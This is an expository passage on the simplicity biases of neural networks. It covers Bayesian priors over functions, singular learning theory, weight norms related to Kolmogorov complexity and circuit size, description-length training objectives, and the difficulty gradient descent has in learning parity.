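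In 2021, Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Joar Skalse and Louis compared the two procedures on a range of data sets and architectures, and found that the probabilities roughly agreed. The 2025 paper went further and predicted the outcome of training from the prior and the data alone. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1−ε)^m. If it is wrong on 5% of inputs, it fits 64 examples about 4% of the time. Mingard and colleagues grouped the functions by complexity and calculated

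$$P(K\mid S)\;\propto\;P(K)\,\left\langle(1-\varepsilon)^m\right\rangle_K$$

P(K) is the chance that random weights give a function of complexity K. The brackets stand for an average over the five most accurate functions of that complexity. These matter most because a function's chance of fitting all the examples falls exponentially as its error grows.

They compared these predictions with 1,000 training runs, each with new initial weights and a new training set. For three target functions and several training set sizes, the calculation captured the main trends in both the ordered and the chaotic network. Averaging over one or fifty functions instead of five made little difference. The Bayesian posterior for an infinitely wide network, which can be calculated exactly in a similar setting, also closely matched the trained networks there.

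This is good evidence that the prior largely determines the complexity of small networks' solutions. It is weaker evidence that gradient descent resembles Bayesian sampling, because the comparison groups functions by complexity. Two methods could find functions of complexity 60 equally often but still find different ones.

Mingard's thesis concludes that training approximates Bayesian inference in wide networks, but that the approximation fails when networks learn features, which are internal representations suited to the task. Mingard and colleagues likewise offer the prior as an explanation of why large networks generalise at all, but not of why some generalise better than others. They expect that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training method adds.

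### Random networks that fit the data

Theorems can replace some of this evidence for networks whose weights are random except that they must fit the data. In 2024, Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved that such networks generalise well if a much narrower network, the teacher, could have produced the labels.

Suppose, for example, that the teacher has 100 inputs, one layer of 10 units and one output, so it has 1,010 weights. Each weight takes one of 16 values, including zero, and so needs four bits. The student has 1,000 units. It computes the teacher's function if 10 of its units copy the teacher's and the outgoing weights of the other 990 are zero. These conditions fix 2,000 weights, or 8,000 bits, and the 99,000 weights leading into the other 990 units can take any values. The student therefore computes the teacher's function with probability at least 2^(−8000).

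A function that is wrong on more than 10% of inputs fits 55,000 random examples with probability below 0.9^55000, or about 2^(−8360). Random students that fit the examples therefore very rarely have such a high error. The same calculation based on all 404,000 bits of the student's weights would require more than 2.6 million examples. Ebtekar and colleagues connect this kind of result with experiments in which networks found by random search, without gradients, generalised well.

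The theorem favours functions that need few weights. A network without loops uses each weight once per input, so fewer weights mean both a shorter description and fewer operations. The result includes no separate penalty for computation time, and it cannot show whether description length or the number of operations matters.

### Which features networks choose as data grow

A bias towards simple functions can also lead to bad predictions, for example if a network recognises water birds by the water behind them. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict when a network will switch from one feature to another. If a model p has a description of L(p) bits and there are N training examples, they compare models by

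$$L(p)+N\,D(p)$$

where D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label compared with the true probabilities. Suppose the background takes 100 bits to describe and costs 0.3 extra bits per label, while the shape of the bird takes 1,000 bits and costs 0.1. The background gives the shorter total up to 4,500 examples, and the shape does so from then on.

The experiments trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was small or large, using its shape, its colour or a small watermark at the edge of the image. Colour was easy to use but unreliable, while the watermarks were highly predictive but hard to use because the network had to memorise many patterns. With more data, networks switched from colour to shape in one set of experiments and from shape to watermarks in another. The first switch helped, but the second made the networks less reliable, since watermarks may not be predictive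 in new images. A larger set of watermark patterns delayed the switch to watermarks, as predicted. Across all variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) for a feature by prequential coding, from how quickly a network learns that feature when it is the only useful one, so a feature counts as "simple" if networks learn it from few examples. The experiments show that this estimate predicts which feature a network will choose when several are available, but they don't show that it matches the length of a program. The formula has no term for running time. If networks need more examples to learn slow computations, the estimate would include that difficulty without separating it from length. The theory also predicts that networks switch suddenly between features, but real networks changed gradually and used both features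 for a while.

### How fast the region of good weights shrinks

P(f) counts all settings that compute exactly the same function. For networks with continuous outputs, it is more useful to ask how many settings come close to the best one. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, does this for small regions of parameter space. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings whose average loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

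$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The multiplicity m is a whole number that makes a smaller correction. If λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly as ε falls, so even very good solutions occupy a fairly large region.

The table compares three losses with two weights, each between −1 and 1. In the first, changing either weight raises the loss. In the other two, the second weight has no effect, and in the third the loss is also very flat near the minimum. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theory with three shapes that have these coefficients.

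| Loss | λ | Share of settings with loss below 0.01 | Share below 0.0001 | λ log₂ n for a million examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 0.79% | 0.0079% | about 20 bits |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 10% | 1% | about 10 bits |
| w₁⁴ | 1/4 | 32% | 10% | about 5 bits |

The first loss is regular, which means it curves upwards in every direction from a single minimum. A regular model with d weights has λ = d/2. Neural networks are not regular. For example, a network with one weight in each of two layers might compute w₁w₂x. If the correct output is always zero, the loss is proportional to w₁²w₂², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. This loss has λ = 1/2, with a multiplicity of 2.

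The last column of the table comes from Watanabe's formula for a Bayesian learner that averages over all settings of the weights. After n examples, its total log loss is about

$$nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\ln n$$

where L_n(w*) is the average loss of the best setting w*. The second term is the learner's regret against that setting. In this formula both terms use natural logarithms, so dividing by ln 2 converts them to bits.

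The formula also predicts which of two solutions' neighbourhoods will have more posterior weight. If both solutions fit equally well and their values of λ differ by 1, then after a million examples the neighbourhood with the smaller λ has about a million times as much weight, ignoring constant factors. A solution with slightly higher loss can have more weight for a while if its λ is small enough. For example, if its loss is 0.001 higher and its λ is 20 lower, its neighbourhood has more weight until about 250,000 examples.

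Urdshals and colleagues prove that λ also measures a description length. A sender transmits n data points to a receiver who already knows the architecture. The sender first names a region of weights that predict equally well to within some tolerance, using a shorter code word for a larger region. Shrinking the tolerance helps only down to about 1/n, since the data cannot support finer distinctions. The total message is then about λ log n longer than one coded using the true source. The code describes a place in one network's parameter space and does not refer to a program's length or running time.

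λ is hard to calculate. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives upper bounds for small architectures. For larger ones, *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025) introduces an estimator that takes a random walk through the weights near a trained solution and measures the average rise in loss.

Urdshals and colleagues checked such estimates of λ on language models from the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss rose by 0.5. Over much of training, the number of values needed was linearly related to the estimated λ (R² = 0.98). However, the fits leave out some stages of training, and part of the agreement may arise because both quantities grew as training went on. The estimates of λ also depend on the method's settings and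 probably differ from the true values.

### Attempts to connect volume with program length

If λ or a similar volume could be tied to K, results about universal induction would carry over to Bayesian learning with neural networks. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, takes a step in this direction. Choose any setting w*, and let C be minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of all settings whose predictions agree with those of w* to within ε bits on every possible input. A Bayesian learner that starts with equal weight on all settings then has an expected total log loss over N examples of at most

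$$\text{loss of } w^* + C + N\varepsilon$$

The proof reuses the mixture argument. It drops all settings outside this region, which can only raise the learner's calculated loss. If the region's share is 2^(−1000), ε is 0.001 and N is 100,000, the learner's total loss is at most 1,100 bits more than that of w*.

Standard singular learning theory assumes that all examples come from the same distribution. Bushnaq's bound doesn't, so it would also cover a network that learns from pictures of animals outdoors and then classifies animals indoors. But its C is larger, because the parameter settings must agree on every input, not just on average over typical ones.

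C plays the role of program length in this bound, but it may not equal the length of any program. Bushnaq therefore states two conjectures. The first is that a learner that mixes programs does nearly as well as one that mixes parameter settings of a network. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true, because a program can simulate the network. The second is that the network learner does nearly as well as the program learner, which Bushnaq expects to fail for many architectures. For example, a family of polynomials counts as a network under the broad definition used here, but it can hardly imitate all programs. The second conjecture might hold for networks that can run arbitrary programs within some limit, such as recurrent networks, but nobody has proved it.

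Bushnaq's earlier sketch, *Proof idea*, described Bayesian learning on recurrent networks as equivalent to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited length, time and memory. *From SLT to AIT* leaves open whether researchers can estimate C for real networks the way they estimate λ.

In this comparison, time matters only as a hard limit on the number of steps. Changing the machine may require raising that limit from t to about t log t. Even if both conjectures were true, they would connect networks to the fixed limits on length and steps, not to a speed prior.

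In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) calculate learning coefficients for programs. They give a universal machine a small chance of misreading each entry in a program's table of instructions. The error probabilities are continuous, so they form a parameter space like a network's, in which ordinary programs are the points without errors. A program's learning coefficient λ depends on how much small errors change its output.

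One of their examples checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. There are 30 independent ways to introduce small errors into this program. To second order, 24 of them have no effect on the loss, and two further combinations cancel out. Programs that compute the same function can differ in how such errors affect the loss, so the Bayesian posterior can assign a higher probability to one program than to another of the same length. λ is therefore not simply program length. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) also treats description length and the learning coefficient as separate notions of simplicity.

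For running time, the most interesting result concerns programs that correct errors. If a program still gives the right answer after any C errors of certain chosen kinds, and there are d such kinds, then the coefficient for those errors is at most

$$\frac{d}{2(C+1)}$$

When d is 10, the bound is 5 for a program that corrects no errors and 2.5 for one that corrects any single error. A standard way to correct errors is to repeat a calculation several times and take the majority answer, which makes the program slower. A Bayesian learner might therefore prefer a slower program to a faster one with the same output, whereas a speed prior favors the faster one.

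However, Murfet and Troiani have not proved that this happens. The formula gives only an upper bound, so the program without correction could still have the smaller coefficient. The formula also covers only the chosen errors, and the extra instructions for correcting them may introduce new ones. All programs run for the same fixed number of steps, so here too there is a time limit but no penalty that grows with running time. The choice of machine also matters, and no known result corresponds to the invariance theorem for K. A machine with a built-in shortcut for part of a program would completely hide that part's structure.

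### Why volume may not explain generalisation

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* denies that the theory explains why neural networks generalise, partly because λ depends on how a model uses its weights. Someone could design a model in which almost every setting of the weights computes x² and only a few compute the constant function 0. If both functions fit the data, the posterior would favour x², as the theory predicts, but that would not make x² simpler or more likely to be right on new inputs. To explain generalisation, one also has to show that ordinary architectures give large volumes to the functions that occur in real data. The seven-bit experiments support this for ordered networks, but the chaotic networks show that it doesn't hold for every network.

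The other main objection is that real training is not Bayesian sampling. Watanabe's formula describes a learner that averages over all settings of the weights and has a very large number of examples. Gradient descent follows a single path and may never reach the region with the most posterior probability.

Cryptography provides examples in which Bayesian learning and efficient training must perform very differently. If a network is large enough to run a secure pseudorandom generator with the seed stored in its weights, a Bayesian learner makes relatively few errors when predicting a long output from the generator, but no efficient training method can do noticeably better than chance. P(f) and λ don't account for the time it takes to find a solution, so a function can have most of the posterior probability even though gradient descent has almost no chance of finding it.

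## Small weights, short programs and small circuits

We can also compare functions by how small a network's weights can be while it still computes them. If complicated functions need larger weights, training with weight decay should favour simple functions, in some sense of "simple". Two recent theorems give different precise versions of that sense. In a looped network, the smallest possible weights depend on the length of the shortest program for the function, while in a network without loops, a related measure of the weights depends on the size of the smallest circuit, which also penalises long running times.

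### Looped networks and program length

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies looped transformers. A transformer is a network that processes a sequence of positions and uses attention layers to copy information from one position to another. Musat's version applies a single block of layers repeatedly. The sequence gains an empty position after every step, so the network never runs out of memory. One output signals when to stop. Every weight is a whole multiple of a fixed number δ, such as 1/16, and has a fixed maximum size.

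The weight norm ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the p-th powers of the weights' absolute values. For p = 2 it is the sum of squares that weight decay penalises. Musat proves that for every computable function f that returns an answer on all inputs,

$$\min_{\theta\text{ computes }f}\frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p}\;\sim\;\frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

The sign ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to one as K(f) grows. The theorem depends on the fixed precision, because a single weight with unlimited precision could hold any amount of information in its digits. When precision is fixed, each non-zero weight adds at least δᵖ to the norm, so the quantity on the left, the "scaled norm" S, is at least the number of non-zero weights.

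One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Units with no non-zero incoming weights always output zero, so Musat removes them. At most about S units then remain, and no weight matrix has more than about S rows or columns. To write the network down, one goes through each matrix row by row and lists the columns of the non-zero weights, at a cost of log₂ S bits each. The number of entries per row and the values of the weights add only a term proportional to S. A fixed program can read this list and run the network, so

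$$K(f)\le S\log_2 S+O(S)$$

and S cannot be much smaller than K(f)/log₂ K(f).

The other half turns a program into a network. It relies on the fact that the position of a weight can carry much more information than its value. A single non-zero entry in a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix can be in any of a million places, which makes its position worth about 20 bits. Musat stores the program as a pattern of zeros and δs in one large matrix, and a small set of extra weights reads the pattern back:

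1. Two counters keep track of the current row and column.
2. The network selects the current column, adds δ to the entry in the current row, and subtracts δ from every entry.
3. A ReLU sets negative values to zero. Only the entry in the current row can survive, and it keeps its original value.
4. The counters move on to the next entry.

The network writes the result into its sequence of positions, which serves as the tape of a universal Turing machine. A fixed set of weights, the same size for every program, simulates that machine, decodes the program and runs it. The reader's share of the weights becomes negligible for long programs.

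For a million-bit program, K/log₂ K is about 50,000. This gives the order of magnitude, but the two sides of the theorem converge very slowly. With the matrix size in Musat's proof, the pattern for a million bits needs about 375,000 non-zero entries. A larger matrix would reduce the total, including the reader, to roughly 160,000.

A program's running time has no effect on the norm of the network's weights. The matrix in Musat's proof has about 6.3 million entries for a million-bit program, and the network reads one per step, so loading the program takes about 6.3 million steps. The program can then run for any length of time with the same weights.

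### What weight decay would find at the optimum

Suppose a learner could find the weights that truly minimise the training loss plus λ times the norm. Musat compares this learner with one that minimises the ordinary description length, K(f) plus the bits needed to state the data given f. Since the norm grows like K/log₂ K, the penalty λ has to make up for the missing logarithm. The right choice is

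$$\lambda\approx\delta^{-p}\log_2 C^*$$

where C* is the shortest description length that any function achieves on the data. If C* is a million bits, every weight of size δ should cost about 20 bits. Nobody knows C* beforehand, but a rough guess is enough, because a guess twice too large only changes the cost from 20 bits to 21. With this λ, the description length of the learner's solution, divided by C*, tends to one.

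This guarantee is too weak for the convergence result of Li and colleagues, which requires a learner to stay within a fixed number of bits of the minimum. Under Musat's limit, the difference in bits can still grow without bound. The limit also concerns a series of tasks whose best solutions become more and more complex, so it does not cover a learner that receives ever more data from one simple source.

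A bound on errors follows from the same description of a network by its non-zero weights. If a network fits n random examples perfectly and halts on every input, then with probability at least 1 − ε over the choice of examples, its error rate on new ones is below

$$\frac{S\log_2 S+cS+\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n}$$

for some constant c. With S at 50,000, the first term is about 780,000, so even if one ignores the other two it takes 7.8 million examples to guarantee an error rate below 10%. The total number of weights does not appear in the formula. A network with a billion weights gets the same guarantee as a small one if its norm is the same, which could help explain why large networks can generalise even though they are able to memorise random data.

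The result is about the best possible weights, and Musat does not discuss whether training finds them. Most large networks are also trained with weight decay that is applied separately from the gradient step, so their training does not exactly minimise a loss plus a norm.

### Why the norm does not give a prior over programs

Mingard and colleagues found that random weights in networks without loops produce, to some extent, something like the universal prior. Musat's partial results suggest that this does not hold for looped networks. They concern networks of growing size whose weights are drawn independently from one distribution, which may change with the network's size. The outcome depends on the expected number of non-zero weights.

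If that number grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm tends to zero. If it stays finite, almost no network ever outputs anything. To produce output, some unit must have a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero weight to the output, and a few non-zero weights placed at random in a huge network rarely include such a pair. With an average of μ non-zero weights among d, the chance that a network ever outputs a symbol or halts is at most 2μ²/d. For 1,000 non-zero weights among a billion, this bound is 0.2%.

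Musat leaves open whether the case with infinitely many non-zero weights could still yield a sensible prior over programs. Weights with a large norm can still compute a simple function, since many weight settings can compute the same function.

The smallest norm can rank functions by complexity, but it penalises complex ones too weakly to define a prior directly. If each function had a weight of 2^(−S), for instance, the weights would add up to infinity. There are roughly 2^1,000,000 functions with a complexity of about a million bits, and each would have a weight of about 2^(−50,000). With a base larger than 2, the same problem appears for more complex functions. This weak penalty is also why λ has to increase with the complexity of the task.

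### Circuits pay for every operation

A network without loops needs a new layer, with its own weights, for each additional step of a calculation. This makes it more like a Boolean circuit, in which signals only move forward through AND, OR and NOT gates. Each gate operates once, so a circuit that performs more operations has to be larger.

A standard result in *Complexity Theory* (Arora and Barak, 2006) is that if a Turing machine answers questions of a given length in T steps, a circuit with about T² gates can answer them too, or about T log T gates with a more careful construction. The circuit contains a small group of gates for each step of the machine. A chip that loops needs far fewer gates because it reuses them at every step. For example, a chip with 50,000 gates that runs for a million steps corresponds to a circuit of about 50 billion gates.

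A circuit can also contain data. Since it handles inputs of only one length, its designer can build in any facts about those inputs. In the extreme case, the circuit is a lookup table that stores every answer, and every yes-or-no function of n bits has such a circuit, of size about n·2ⁿ. Arora and Barak describe a problem that no program can solve but that has tiny circuits. The problem has one yes-or-no question for each input length, so each circuit needs to store only one bit, but no program can compute all the bits.

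Circuit size therefore limits description length as well as time. There are at most s^(3s) circuits with s gates, so about 3s log₂ s bits are enough to specify one. As in Musat's theorem, the logarithm arises because most of these bits specify which gates are connected. A short description doesn't guarantee a small circuit, because a short program that runs for a long time may need an enormous one.

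A theorem by Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2006), in *Power from Random Strings*, makes the mixture of length and time explicit. They use a complexity measure called KT, which is easy to confuse with Levin's Kt. KT is the smallest value of

$$|d|+T$$

where d is a description of a string and T is the time a fixed machine needs to work out any single bit of the string from d. The string here is the list of a function's answers on all inputs of m bits. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) states the bounds as follows. If the function's KT is κ and its smallest circuit has size s, then s is at most a constant times κ²(κ² + m), and κ is at most a constant times s²(log s + log m). Up to such polynomial factors, circuit size is thus the length of a description plus the time needed to use it.

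KT adds the number of steps to the description length, whereas Kt adds only its logarithm. KT still doesn't favour literal listings over patterns, because it counts only the time needed to compute one bit. A short description can produce any bit of a regular string such as 0101… in a few steps, while a listing has to contain the entire string.

The table compares three ways to compute the same yes-or-no function of 20 bits. The circuit sizes use the T log T and n·2ⁿ formulas and leave out constant factors.

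| Method | Program length in bits | Length + log₂ time | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, slow program (2^60 steps per answer) | 100 | 160 | about 7 × 10^19 |
| Longer, fast program (2^10 steps per answer) | 130 | 140 | about 10,000 |
| Lookup table | about 1 million | about 1 million | about 20 million |

A learner that minimises program length chooses the slow program. A looped network with the smallest norm would do the same if the trade-off arose between much longer programs, but Musat's theorem implies nothing at 100 bits. The S_Kt penalty (third column) and circuit size both favour the fast program. However, circuit size ranks the lookup table far ahead of the slow program, whereas the S_Kt penalty reverses that order. If a network is biased towards small circuits, it should therefore memorise in cases where a learner based on S_Kt would still look for a slow rule.

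Many current networks fall between these two models. A transformer without loops reuses each layer's weights at every position of its input. If it writes out intermediate steps before answering, it also reuses all its layers for each new word. Musat counts this as a form of looping and expects the norm theorem to hold for most looped architectures that can run arbitrary programs.

### A norm that tracks circuit size

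Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates circuit size to the weights of residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. The functions in question return real numbers, which a circuit can only approximate. Let C(f, ε) be the number of gates in the smallest circuit that approximates f with an average error of at most ε. (The average is the root mean square over inputs.) Jacot groups functions by how fast this number grows as the permitted error shrinks:

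$$C(f,\varepsilon)\le c\,\varepsilon^{-\gamma}$$

If γ is 3, halving the error takes eight times as many gates.

Jacot's results centre on functions with γ above 2, which he calls the "Harder than Monte Carlo" regime. Monte Carlo methods, which estimate an average from random samples, need about ε^(−2) samples to reach an error of ε. If 1,000 functions each need ε^(−γ) gates, a circuit that averages them by computing all of them to full accuracy would be 1,000 times as large as a circuit for one. But one can instead estimate the average from randomly chosen functions, computing many of them crudely and only a few accurately. When γ is above 2, the few accurate calculations account for most of the gates, so the average needs only a constant factor more gates than a single function does, however many functions there are.

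The set of functions below a given complexity is then convex, up to a constant. Convexity matters because gradient methods often work well on convex problems, while searching for the smallest circuit normally means trying discrete combinations. Jacot argues that language models are far inside this regime. In one well-known set of measurements, their test loss fell in proportion to N^(−0.095) with N training examples. Applying Jacot's formula for squared error, N^(−2/(2+γ)), gives a γ of about 19. Halving the error would then take around half a million times as many gates.

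The measure of a network's weights is also more complicated than the norm in weight decay. A simplified version is

$$R_{\text{lin}}(\theta)=\sum_i|\theta_i|\,\left\|\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial\theta_i}\right\|$$

so each weight counts in proportion to its size and to how strongly it affects the output. A large weight that hardly affects the output adds little. The idea behind the formula is that one can remove connections at random, keep the important ones with higher probability, and scale up those that remain. By a rough calculation, about R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the error below ε. If R is 10 and ε is 0.1, this is 10,000 connections, even if the original network had billions. The rigorous theorem uses a related measure, R(θ), that also controls how errors grow as they pass through the layers.

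The theorem shows that if the smallest R needed to approximate f to within ε grows like ε^(1−ω), with ω above 1, then f has circuits of size about ε^(−2ω). In the other direction, if f has circuits of size about ε^(−ω) and is smooth enough, some residual networks approximate f with R growing no faster than about ε^(1−ω). Both results omit logarithmic terms and factors that depend on the number of inputs and outputs.

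The exponents differ by a factor of two, so turning a circuit into a network and back can square its size. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, a learner that minimises R is only guaranteed to find one with about a million gates. Jacot suspects the gap is this large only for functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular. For functions built from several smooth steps, known results come much closer to the best possible exponent.

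Two further differences between R and circuit size affect which functions a learner would favour. First, R also measures smoothness. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold needs only a tiny circuit, because it is a simple comparison, but a network needs ever larger weights to imitate the jump more closely. Second, the upper bound on R uses a count that is higher for circuits with many layers, instead of the plain number of gates. For 10,000 gates, this count is about 32,000 if they are arranged in 10 equal layers and a million if they form a single chain. Taken at face value, this is an extra penalty on long sequential calculations, but Jacot thinks it is probably an artefact of the proof, so it is at most a hint that such networks are biased against them.

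These results do not prove that gradient descent minimises R. Jacot leaves the training dynamics to future work and reports only early signs that the convexity helps. If one-way functions exist, no efficient method can always find a circuit whose size is at most the square of the smallest circuit's size, because such a method could learn every function that has a small circuit. Jacot hopes instead that training can learn large circuits made of small parts, one part at a time. The difficulty would then depend mainly on the size of the largest part, though for parts connected in sequence, the intermediate results probably have to be correlated with the final output to guide the learning.

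### Charging for description length directly

If the usual norm is only a rough substitute for program length, one can put a better measure of description length into the training objective. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, construct such objectives for transformers. Their aim is a description length whose minimum is at most a constant number of bits above

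$$\min_f\;\{K_R(f)-\log_2 p(Y\mid X;f)\}$$

Here X and Y are the inputs and labels, and K_R(f) is the length of the shortest program for f that stays within a limit R on time and memory. The constant must not depend on the data or on R. As R increases, the objective then eventually compresses any data set as well as the best program does, up to that constant. Musat's result for weight decay guarantees only a ratio that tends to one.

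To show that such objectives exist, they write a program into extra tokens placed before the input. Each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the network, holds one bit of the program. The remaining weights act as an interpreter that simulates a universal Turing machine, so they are the same for every program and take a constant number of bits to encode.

A prior that allows only networks of this form would be useless for training, since a small change to any weight would give a network with zero probability. Shaw and colleagues therefore design a second objective that works with gradient descent. Each weight has a distribution over values instead of a single value, and groups of weights share a prior made up of several bell curves. Each weight adds to the objective the number of bits by which its distribution differs from the shared prior. Weights that cluster around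 a few common values add few bits, and an unused weight can match the prior and add none. In the construction above, the prior for the program tokens has narrow peaks at −1 and +1, so each program bit adds exactly one bit and unused tokens add none.

This guarantee requires all layers to share the same weights, as in a looped network. Shaw and colleagues also analyze simpler codes that lack this and other features. If the layers have separate weights and the code uses a fixed number of bits for each weight, the bound on the description length grows in proportion to the number of layers. This acts as a penalty on the time available to the network, whether or not the program uses it.

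Their main experiment used parity, the task of telling whether a bit string has an odd or even number of 1s. The training set had 100,000 strings of up to 20 bits, and the test strings had 21 to 40 bits. They trained a 42-layer transformer from random weights, once with the usual loss and once with the new objective. For comparison, they also started from weights compiled from a simple program that reads one bit of the string per layer and flips a stored bit whenever it reads a 1.

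| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the network | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Usual loss | – | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled program | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks labelled the training strings perfectly. The objective was more than 3,000 times lower for the network that generalises than for the one that training found, so the fault lay with the optimiser, which failed to find the better network. Replacing Adam, a standard optimiser, with plain stochastic gradient descent reduced accuracy on longer strings to 49.6%.

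To find out why, Shaw and colleagues trained a much smaller network, with 16 hidden units, to copy four bits. A hand-built solution had a total description length of 99 bits, while the best result from random weights had 337. The hand-built solution's shared prior had several narrow peaks, so common values took few bits to encode. During training from random weights, the peaks merged into one broad curve, so no value had an especially short code and nothing pushed the weights to cluster around a few values. Shaw and colleagues suggest that this merging is one likely cause of the failure. They did not show that preventing it would solve the parity task, and they tried only a few of the possible starting points and training schedules.

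The copying network also shows how the weight norm and description length can disagree at small scales. Its hand-built solution has only three distinct weight values, 0, 20 and −10, so it is easy to describe, but ordinary weight decay would heavily penalise its large weights. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which Matan Abudy and colleagues started training from recurrent networks that solved algorithmic tasks perfectly. Penalties on the weight norm pushed the weights away from the solution, while a penalty on description length did not. This is a reason to doubt that weight decay favours short programs in networks of ordinary size, though it doesn't contradict Musat's theorem, which concerns fixed-precision networks and ever more complex functions.

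## Whether gradient training favours fast computation

Training may never reach the solution that a complexity measure ranks higher, as happened in the parity experiment by Shaw and colleagues. Besides short programs and fast programs, networks may therefore favour functions for which the gradient measurably indicates which way to move each weight. These three preferences often lead to different solutions.

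### How long a network can compute

In a network without loops, depth is a fixed limit on running time. Training doesn't reward the network for computing its answer in fewer layers, because all of them run anyway.

Suppose a transformer is given a list of 100 shuffles of five cups and has to output the final order. The obvious method is to update the order after each shuffle. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains why a transformer using this method runs out of layers. Each update needs the result of the previous one, and lower layers at later positions cannot use what higher layers computed at earlier positions, so each update has to happen in a higher layer than the one before.

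A network can use fewer layers by merging shuffles in pairs. Two successive shuffles amount to one, so 100 shuffles become 50, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1, in seven rounds. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove that transformers can do this for every finite-state machine, a device that has a fixed set of states and changes state with each symbol it reads. The number of layers grows only like the logarithm of the input's length, and for many machines a constant number is enough. Parity needs only one layer, in which attention adds up the ones and the units after it turn the count into "odd" or "even". For shuffles of five objects, no constant number of layers works at every length unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of problems that researchers believe to be different, are the same.

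"Fast" can therefore mean taking few steps in total or few successive rounds. A speed prior counts every step of a serial machine, whereas depth limits only the number of rounds. Merging the shuffles in pairs reduces the rounds but not the total steps.

Looped networks and language models that write out intermediate steps can exceed this limit. Each written token becomes input to the first layer, so a 40-layer model that writes 50 tokens can pass a result through 2,000 layers in succession.

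### Why gradient descent struggles with parity

In the standard parity-learning test, the label is the parity of k of the n input bits, and the learner doesn't know which bits are relevant. A program for this function is a short loop plus a list of positions, and it runs almost instantly. For k = 4 and n = 50, there are 230,300 possible choices of bits, so the list takes about 18 bits. A learner with enough time needs little data. Each wrong choice of bits agrees with a random example half the time, so after 25 examples the chance that any wrong choice still fits is below 1%.

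Gradient descent learns much less from each example. If each bit is either +1 or −1, the parity of several bits is their product. If the correct answer is x₁x₂x₃x₄ and a learner guesses x₁x₂x₃x₅, the two agree whenever x₄ equals x₅, which is half the time. A guess with three correct positions is therefore no more accurate than a guess with none. Barak, Edelman and colleagues describe this as the source of the difficulty in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022).

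The same problem appears in the gradient. For a network f with average squared error L on labels y,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[(y-f(x))\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\right]$$

The label affects the gradient only through the average of y times ∂f/∂w, which measures how strongly the label correlates with a function that the network supplies. Different parities are uncorrelated, so if that function has an average square of one, its squared correlations with all 230,300 candidates add up to at most one. A typical correlation is then at most about 0.002, and detecting it against random variation takes around 230,000 examples. With 25 relevant bits out of 50, there are about 10^14 candidates, so by the same estimate detection takes about 10^14 examples.

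Networks can nevertheless learn parities of a few bits, because the first gradient already differs slightly between the relevant bits and the others. Barak and colleagues show this for a single ReLU unit with equal weights on all inputs, which is active when most bits are +1. Suppose there are five input bits and the label is the parity of the first two. If training rewards agreement between the unit's output and the label, the first step of gradient descent raises each of the two relevant weights by 3/16 of the step size and lowers each of the other three by 1/16. For k relevant bits out of n, this gap shrinks to about n^(−(k−1)/2), so finding the relevant bits takes about n^(k−1) examples. With 50 bits, that is about 125,000 examples when k is 4 and about 800 billion when k is 8, ignoring constant factors.

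The experiments are consistent with this. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on parities of two to four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable step size, each kind solved every problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. In most cases the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly, although the weights had been moving towards the relevant bits during that time. None of a million runs on small problems succeeded unusually early, whereas some would have if gradient descent had been guessing at random.

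The difficulty comes from the kind of feedback gradient descent receives. If the labels contain no errors, a computer can find the relevant bits quickly by treating the examples as a system of linear equations, which takes about n examples and n³ steps (Kim and Suzuki, 2024, *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*). Researchers have designed unusual networks in which gradient descent imitates such a method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns that the lower bounds apply most cleanly to gradient descent that averages over the whole data distribution and then adds noise. For any other procedure, someone has to show separately that it uses only weak correlations.

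Once a small share of the labels are wrong, solving linear equations no longer works. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) relies on the conjecture that every algorithm then needs a running time of n raised to a power proportional to k. If this is true, gradient descent is slow on noisy parity because the short, fast program is too hard to find, which is also why nobody can predict a pseudorandom string. *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025) proves a similar hardness result for learning unknown finite-state machines from averages over the data.

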